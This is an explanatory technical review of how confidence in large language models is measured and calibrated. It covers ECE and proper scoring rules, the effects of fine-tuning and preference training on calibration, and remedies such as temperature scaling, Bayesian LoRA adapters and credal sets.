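# Calibrating the confidence of large language models: what evidential and Dirichlet-based methods add

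## What confidence and calibration mean for a language model

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence a system attaches to its answers and the share of those answers that are correct. For example, if a large language model (LLM) is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. People and programs that use a model's output need well-calibrated confidence to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first, but developers seldom publish calibration figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical documents of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They present the review as an illustration, not a complete survey.

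Evidential methods are one proposed remedy for poor calibration. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each possible answer, whereas an evidential classifier outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of such probabilities. The spread of this distribution indicates how much evidence supports them. Judging whether this extra information helps requires knowing where a language model's probabilities come from and how researchers score them.

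### From logits to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Some evidential methods try to recover information from the overall level of the logits, which the probabilities don't reflect.

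The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. It usually draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to different texts. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the capital of Scotland. The output may be a full sentence naming Edinburgh, a shorter one, or, through an unlucky draw, "Glasgow". Before applying the softmax, the software divides the logits by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the draws vary more.

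Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its internal matrices, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of examples for one task. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, which raises the log-probability of the labelled answer. Result tables in the uncertainty literature often list this method as MAP, for "maximum a posteriori".

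Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation to reduce this. The method freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Newer uncertainty methods still build on this adapter, including *BaLoRA* (2026), a Bayesian version.

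### Three different numbers called confidence

The oldest of the three is the probability of an answer token. It is easiest to read in a multiple-choice test, where the whole answer is one letter. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) rescaled the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 assigned to the letters A to D so that they summed to one, and took the chosen letter's probability as the model's confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured confidence in written answers indirectly, with a method they named P(True). The model writes an answer, the researcher asks in a second prompt whether that answer is true or false, and the probability the model assigns to "True" is the measure of confidence.

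Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes in its output, such as "I am 80% sure". Users can read it without access to the model's token probabilities. But the model generates the percentage like any other text, so it doesn't necessarily match those probabilities.

Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers requires running the same question several times. If 12 of 16 samples name Edinburgh, the confidence in Edinburgh is 0.75. This method assumes that the variation between samples reflects the model's uncertainty about the world, an assumption that *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) states explicitly. But a model that has learned a common falsehood may repeat it in all 16 samples, which gives the false answer a confidence of 1.

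The three scores can differ widely for the same model. Matta and colleagues computed a stated score, a P(True)-style score and a 16-sample agreement score for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 short factual questions. The agreement score ranked a right answer above a wrong one in about 83% of random pairs, compared with 56% and 60% for the other two. Those two scores were close to certainty whether the answer was right or wrong.

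Even for a fixed answer, token probability depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets, kept each answer and its correctness label fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. The average rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, switching between these two prompts changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated. A claim that a model is overconfident should therefore specify the prompt and the kind of confidence measured.

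### Why free text is harder than multiple choice

Confidence is harder to measure in free text than in multiple choice, where four lettered options cover every possible answer and each is a single token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. If these had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the model would put a total of 0.9 on the right city, but no single string would have a probability above 0.5. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each come to only 0.35. Researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.9 in this case but is no longer the probability of any event.

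Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the wording problem by sampling many answers, using a second model to reduce each to a short standard form, and counting how often each form occurs. This produces a list of options like the one in multiple choice, but the result depends on how well the second model reduces the answers.

Correctness is also less clear-cut. Evaluators have to decide whether "George Washington, the first US president" matches a reference answer of "Washington". When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient matching rule with exact string matching, measured accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average, even though the answers and their confidence had not changed. Changing the matching rule therefore also changes any measure that compares confidence with accuracy.

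### Calibration and expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

Calibration can only be judged over a set of answers, and the result depends on which questions are in the set. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time looks perfectly calibrated. But if it gets 95% right in history and 65% in chemistry, it is badly overconfident on chemistry questions.

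Because any test has a finite number of answers, researchers group them into bins by confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 42 of the first group right and 26 of the second. Accuracy is 0.70 in the first bin, which differs from the model's confidence by 0.20, and 0.65 in the second, which differs by 0.05. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers, so here it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

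If all 100 answers have a confidence of 0.68 and 68 of them are right, confidence equals accuracy in the only occupied bin, so ECE is zero. But these confidences don't help a user decide which answers to check. Matta and colleagues make this argument against using calibration as the sole criterion, and *JUCAL* (2026) makes it for classifiers that ignore their input.

ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a bin in which half the predictions are at 0.35 and half at 0.65, with a true rate of 0.5. Mean confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero even though every prediction is off by 0.15. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of answers in each bin, and the two schemes can give different ECE values for the same data.

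Small samples inflate the estimate of calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.8 confidence, often seven or nine will be right instead of eight. The average gap between confidence and accuracy from chance alone is about 0.10 with ten answers and about 0.01 with 1,000. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that measured ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Using fewer bins reduces this noise but lets more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within each bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size, so no fixed number suits every test set.

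ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it takes the absolute value of each gap. In the example above, the answers at 0.9 are overconfident and those at 0.6 are slightly underconfident, and both add to the total. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also points out that a low ECE is easy to achieve when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.97 has an ECE of 0.02.

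### Scores that reward more than calibration

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred, usually averaged over the test set. In multiple choice, that outcome is the correct option. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 if it gave 0.01, and it has no upper limit. NLL is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss in training. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It never exceeds 1 in this form, so a few confident wrong answers affect it less than they affect NLL. A multi-class form sums the squared differences over all options and can reach 2. Both NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting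 the true probabilities.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table applies these measures to the same 100 answers. In its last row, each group's confidence is set to the group's actual accuracy. The NLL column treats "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes.

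| Confidence given | ECE | NLL | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.720 | 0.242 | 0.53 |
| 0.68 every time | 0 | 0.627 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 or 0.65 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.217 | 0.53 |

The correction removes all the calibration error but does not change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The original scores barely ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, so the corrected scores are almost no better than the constant.

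In real systems, too, good calibration and the ability to separate right from wrong answers don't always occur together. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ECE values of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043 for three confidence signals, too close to tell apart statistically. But agreement among answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, where resolution measures how much accuracy differs between high- and low-confidence answers. The ECE figures come from somewhat different question sets for each signal, which weakens the comparison. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found models with high ECE whose confidence still separated right from wrong answers well. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure beside ECE, which seems like a minimum requirement.

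AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also measures ranking. One class of cases counts as positive, such as the wrong answers a user wants to catch. At a given threshold, recall is the share of positives that the score flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. AUPR summarises precision over all levels of recall, and it depends on how common the positives are. For example, a detector for unfamiliar inputs that flags 80% of them and 10% of familiar ones has a precision of 800/900, or 0.89, on a test set with 1,000 of each. With 100 unfamiliar inputs and 1,000 familiar ones, its precision is 80/180, or 0.44. A random score has an expected AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives, while its expected AUROC is 0.5 regardless of that share. AUPR figures from test sets with different shares of positives are therefore not comparable.

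### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and unfamiliar inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and more training data would not remove it. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. Camel and scorpion are both correct, so a model with perfect knowledge of deserts would still spread its probability over several answers. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A model may not know where an obscure nineteenth-century mayor was born, but the question has one correct answer, which a single training document could supply. Either kind of uncertainty can lead a model to assign a probability of 0.25 to each of four options, and the usual calibration metrics treat the two cases alike. Researchers are interested in the Dirichlet distribution partly because it comes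 with formulas for separating the two kinds.

Language does not always fit this division. A question with missing context is uncertain because of its wording, yet the user can resolve the uncertainty by adding a detail. Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction because they consider it often unclear and irrelevant for many applications. Goloburda and colleagues show why the source of uncertainty still matters in practice. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, each with one question that has a single answer, one that has several acceptable answers and one that lacks key context. They then tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models by measuring how much the remaining answers improved when they discarded the most uncertain ones. On their scale, 0 is equivalent to random discarding and 1 is ideal. All 16 scores did worse on the questions with several acceptable answers than on the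 single-answer questions, with stated confidence falling from 0.611 to 0.262.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the data used to train the model or its uncertainty method contained nothing of its kind. When a model was trained on much of the public internet, it is hard to establish that the original training text contained nothing similar, so the term often refers to the smaller data set used for fine-tuning or for the confidence score. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict whether it could answer a question, then tested it on arithmetic, computer code and story completion. Its predictions still helped to separate questions it could answer from those it could not, but were poorly calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports worse calibration on unfamiliar questions, for a score that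 averages stated confidence over agreeing answers. Fine-tuning for calibration cut the score's ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar questions and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

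## Why language-model confidence is often wrong

Commercial models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions, asking each question three times and requesting an answer and a percentage confidence. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a given day. The table shows results for six of the models and for a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

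| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |

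Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly. The small ECE differences at the top of the table could easily be noise, since the test had only 200 questions. Models were also sometimes underconfident. On the eyewitness questions, the stronger models usually reported 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

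These figures cover only stated confidence, because companies often don't give outsiders access to token probabilities. Most of the evidence on causes comes from smaller open models, whose probabilities researchers can read directly.

### Fine-tuning on a small data set

Cross-entropy never stops rewarding higher confidence in a training answer. Take a question with two options, and let g be the amount by which the correct option's logit exceeds the other. The loss is

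log(1 + exp(−g))

At a logit gap of g = 2, the model already picks the right answer, with a confidence of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. At g = 4, the confidence is 0.98 and the loss is 0.018. Widening the gap further always lowers the loss a little more, so training keeps pushing the logits apart long after the answers have stopped changing.

Widening the logit gaps does no harm if the model is as accurate on new questions as on its training questions, but it rarely is. If it gets 80% of new questions right, the best constant confidence is 0.8. That corresponds to a logit gap of 1.39 and an average NLL of 0.50. If fine-tuning has widened every gap to 4, the answers and the accuracy are the same, but the NLL rises to 0.82 and the ECE is 0.18. Guo and colleagues saw this happen in an image classifier, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its test NLL rose.

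Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, attribute the overconfidence of fine-tuned language models to very large capacity combined with little labelled data. They measured discrimination, where the damage is less consistent. They scored answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B lowered the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.747 to 0.689 on one question set and raised it from 0.832 to 0.837 on another. These results are compatible with the mechanism above, because multiplying every two-option gap by the same factor would ruin calibration without changing the order of the answers.

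Pretraining minimizes the same loss, yet it tends to produce good calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short argument for why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Take all the texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability. If their total probability under the model differs from their share of the training distribution, multiplying their probabilities by a suitable factor and rescaling the rest to match would lower the loss. If the model is flexible enough to allow that adjustment, training should have made it by the end. The argument covers only one threshold, which is a weaker condition than zero ECE. It also requires the training loss to reflect the loss on new text, which is reasonable for a huge corpus but not for a few thousand labelled questions that a model can memorize.

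### Preference training

Developers turn a pretrained "base" model into an assistant by post-training it. They usually fine-tune it on example dialogues and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

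The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. It plotted the model's probabilities for options A to D against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this, so in those models at least, most of the miscalibration came from the scale of the logits.

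*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether post-training itself or the chat format causes overconfidence. It used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model was tested in three forms: the base model, the post-trained model with a plain prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns. Average expected calibration error (ECE), computed from the probabilities of all four options, was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 after post-training and 0.22 with the chat template added. Accuracy improved by about five percentage points over the same steps. ECE rose much less for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (from 0.057 to 0.109) than for the smallest Gemma (from 0.062 to 0.421).

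The experiment treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from training on preferences and how much from training on example dialogues. Preferences are a plausible cause. Annotators often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and the reward model inherits this bias, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favour high-confidence responses whether or not they are correct. They also cite Xiao and colleagues, who describe a "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on one preferred answer and neglects alternatives that could be right.

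### Scoring that counts only right answers

Kalai and colleagues mainly argue that developers' tests reward guessing. They explain where false answers come from and why post-training doesn't remove them.

The first part compares writing an answer with a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that assigns probabilities to texts can also act as a judge, by accepting any text whose probability exceeds a threshold. If the judge makes mistakes, so will the writer:

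error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ is the calibration gap at the threshold, which pretraining tends to make small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and declining to answer, so the middle term is small too. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge dates that its training text didn't contain. In the paper's simplified setting, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

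Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and declining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's review, nine graded this way, and the other, WildBench, gave partial credit for declining.

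One proposal is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, adds examples from real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the prompt stated that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. The paper also tests a simple safeguard on four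 frontier models, in which the model generates two answers and declines to respond if they disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

Other researchers have questioned how much the argument establishes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the argument names two contributors to false answers, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, without separating them by experiment. The paper presents its own design as a complement to the theory. It compares questions about obscure but real facts with unanswerable ones, so that the model's ability to answer stays roughly constant while the honest response changes. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes using a benchmark score to choose which model to release from using the benchmark as a training reward, which influences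 the model more directly. If a model trains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every response without the expected number earns zero, so nothing in the reward encourages the model to decline.

Changing the reward changes a model's behaviour. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, which rarely declined to answer, with a reward of one for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty and zero for a wrong answer. Afterwards the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Declining every question would be the safest way to earn this reward on its own, but the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer wrong answers with a moderate reward for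 declining, especially in larger models. These results are better evidence for the claim about incentives than the count of benchmarks is.

All of this concerns whether a model answers, which is a separate matter from the confidence attached to the answer. A model could guess every time and still report an honest 30%. But right-or-wrong rewards can also distort token probabilities. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, and nothing in the question shows which. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

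0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

If answer A is right 60% of the time and the model gives it with probability q, the expected reward is highest at q = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.6. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards answering A every time. Its token probability and the agreement among its samples both approach 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. This is consistent with *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent and observes that calibration can get even worse after reinforcement learning.

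Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", but they use "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that a model's probabilities match the distribution of its training text. A model that declines to answer where the text would contain a specific date departs from that distribution, yet it can still attach accurate confidence to the answers it gives.

### Stated percentages that cluster near the top

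Because post-training had made token probabilities unreliable, researchers tried asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of RLHF models was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, with an ECE about half as large. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated percentages were still too high. Most were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, which the paper suggested might imitate how people talk about certainty.

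Recent work on small open models supports the less hopeful reading. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for an answer and a confidence on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, a harder set. Accuracy fell from 76% to 35%, and the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.215 to 0.595. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, as seems likely, these numbers imply that its average stated confidence only fell from about 97% to 95%, despite the large change in difficulty. Agreement among five samples had an ECE of 0.017 on GSM8K and 0.213 on GSM-Hard, but voting also picks better answers, so the two methods weren't rating identical responses.

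Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found even worse calibration for stated confidence. With the chat template, their post-trained models had an average ECE of about 0.61, compared with 0.22 for answer-token probabilities. Part of the apparent conflict with Tian and colleagues' results comes from the test. The researchers asked about each of the four options separately and did not require the four percentages to add up to 100. A model that reports 90% for every option has an ECE of 0.65, because only a quarter of the options are correct. The test therefore measures how readily a model endorses a suggested answer as well as how confident it is in its own.

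The same researchers found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. They showed each model a question with an answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. With the answer in the assistant's turn, the models' average stated percentage was 18 points higher and P(True) was 16 points higher. Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration, but three quarters of the answers were wrong, so any general drop in confidence would have improved it here.

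A model's activations may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the models' activations that tracks accuracy and is well calibrated. Stated confidence varied along a different direction, almost at right angles to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04). This suggests that stated confidence makes little use of what the activations encode about accuracy. Training can improve the calibration of stated confidence, and in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) it cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049.

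However, clustering can make such training harder, because reinforcement learning can only reward percentages that the model produces. If the model almost always writes 95%, training can seldom reward 40%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* calls this limitation a concentrated prior.

Not every recent model's percentages cluster this way. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's percentages were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, but Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was more accurate when it gave higher percentages.

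### Several valid answers

The causes so far mostly make models look too sure. Splitting probability among valid answers or wordings, as with the desert animals and the versions of "Paris", makes them look too unsure. Suppose a user asks for the name of a noble gas, and a model gives each of the six best-known ones, from helium to radon, a probability of 0.16. The model has a 0.96 probability of answering correctly, but the answer it writes has a probability of only 0.16. Agreement among samples is also low, because they are spread across the six gases.

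This also makes it harder to correct confidence afterwards. Suppose a second question has six possible answers, only one of them right, and the model gives each 0.16 because it hasn't learned which is correct. Token confidence is the same for both questions, but accuracy is 0.96 on the first kind and 0.16 on the second. If a test set contains equal numbers of each, answers at this confidence are right 56% of the time. Raising their confidence to 0.56 would bring their ECE to zero, but confidence would then be far too low on the noble gas question and far too high on questions the model can't answer.

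Grouping answers by meaning handles different wordings, but helium and neon remain separate answers. Asking the model for a percentage avoids adding up probabilities, but in tests by Goloburda and colleagues, stated confidence was also less useful on questions with several acceptable answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing behaviour instead. The evaluator states a confidence threshold in the question and checks, at several thresholds, how often the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. This doesn't require estimating how many correct phrasings exist, but it yields a decision at each threshold rather than a probability for the individual answer.

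## Calibration methods that do not use a Dirichlet distribution

Evidential methods compete with several older or simpler remedies for poor calibration. The cheapest leaves the model's weights alone and rescales its logits.

### Rescaling the logits

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This is the same temperature that controls sampling, but here the developer improves calibration by choosing the T that minimizes NLL on labelled questions from outside the training data. The fine-tuned model described earlier had a logit gap of 4 on every two-option question, a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.80. A temperature of 2.9 shrinks the gap to about 1.39 and the confidence to 0.80, so the ECE falls to zero. The options stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Kadavath and colleagues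 corrected their RLHF models this way.

Temperature scaling needs a labelled sample and the logits or log-probabilities of the options, and it adds almost no computation per answer. Its weakness is that it applies the same temperature to every question. Suppose the logit gap is always 4, but the model gets 95% of history questions right and 65% of chemistry questions. Calibrating each subject separately would require a temperature of about 1.4 for history and about 6.5 for chemistry. The best single temperature for an equal mix is again 2.9, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, too low for history and too high for chemistry.

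Input-dependent versions try to predict the right temperature. *Thermometer* (2024) trains a small auxiliary network to predict a temperature from the language model's internal features. Training uses labelled questions from several tasks and updates only the auxiliary network. The aim is to find a suitable temperature for a new task without labelled answers for it. Adaptive temperature scaling predicts a separate temperature for each token. Both methods need access to the model's internal features, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and both rely on new questions resembling those used in training.

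### Averaging over several sets of weights

A small training set usually fits many settings of the weights about equally well, and ordinary fine-tuning keeps only one. Bayesian methods and ensembles average the predictions of several settings. Suppose three settings all give one question a logit gap of 4, and give a second question gaps of 8, 4 and 0. The average gap is 4 for both questions, but the average probability is 0.98 for the first and 0.83 for the second. Averaging therefore lowers confidence most where the settings disagree, which a single temperature can't do.

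Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a common training technique that sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each step. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but this method leaves it on, runs the same question many times and averages the varying results. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately from different random starting points. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, lists both methods as requiring access to the weights, full training and a lot of computation. LoRA ensembles avoid most of the training computation and memory use by attaching several small adapters to one frozen model, but answering a question with five adapters still takes five runs.

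Laplace-LoRA starts with one adapter trained by ordinary fine-tuning. It approximates the distribution of the adapter's weights by a normal distribution centred on the trained values. The curvature of the loss sets the spread. A weight has a wide spread if changing it hardly affects the loss, because the data barely constrain it. The software then draws, say, 20 sets of adapter weights and averages their predictions. Calculating the full covariance matrix is impractical, because the rank-8 adapter described earlier has 65,536 weights for a single matrix, which would require about 4.3 billion entries. Implementations therefore keep only the diagonal or use a compact approximation called a Kronecker factorization.

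Two successors obtain the spread differently. BLoB learns the average and spread of the adapter weights together during fine-tuning, using a loss that rewards fit to the data and penalizes distance from a prior distribution. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) starts with a trained adapter and searches for the largest random spread that keeps its performance within a set tolerance. Ou and colleagues rate the computation required as high for Laplace-LoRA and BLoB and medium for TFB, since TFB needs no further training.

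### Credal sets: keeping the predictions separate

Averaging discards information about whether the adapters agree. Suppose five adapters, asked for the capital of Australia, give Canberra probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and give the rest to Sydney. The average for Canberra is 0.76, the same as if all five had given it 0.76, even though one adapter prefers Sydney. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) keeps the five predictions as a credal set, which is a set of probability vectors, here the five predictions and every weighted average of them.

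Each answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. In the example, Canberra's lower probability is 0.4 and Sydney's upper probability is 0.6, so the system returns both cities. If all five adapters gave Canberra 0.76, it would return only Canberra. For free text, the system generates likely answers, groups them by meaning and adds each adapter's remaining probability to the upper probabilities. Answers it did not generate can therefore only make the system less likely to return a single answer.

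The paper compares this method with Laplace-LoRA and an ordinary average of the same five adapters. The table gives the ECE for Gemma-2-9B on conversational questions (CoQA), trivia with and without a supporting passage (TriviaQA), and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). The credal method's confidence is the midpoint between the lower and upper probabilities.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, no passage | ARC-Challenge |
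|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no adapter | 0.156 | 0.241 | 0.160 | 0.095 |
| Laplace-LoRA, Kronecker version | 0.271 | 0.435 | 0.110 | 0.068 |
| Five adapters, averaged | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| Five adapters, credal midpoint | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.045 |

Most of the improvement comes from having five adapters, and the credal calculation adds a smaller and less consistent gain. The table has no row for a single adapter without averaging, so some of the gain over the original model may come from fine-tuning. Laplace-LoRA did badly on the questions with a passage, and on TriviaQA much of its calibration error must be underconfidence. It got 90% right among the 80% of questions it was most certain about, so it answered at least 72% of all questions correctly. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most 0.28 of its ECE of 0.435.

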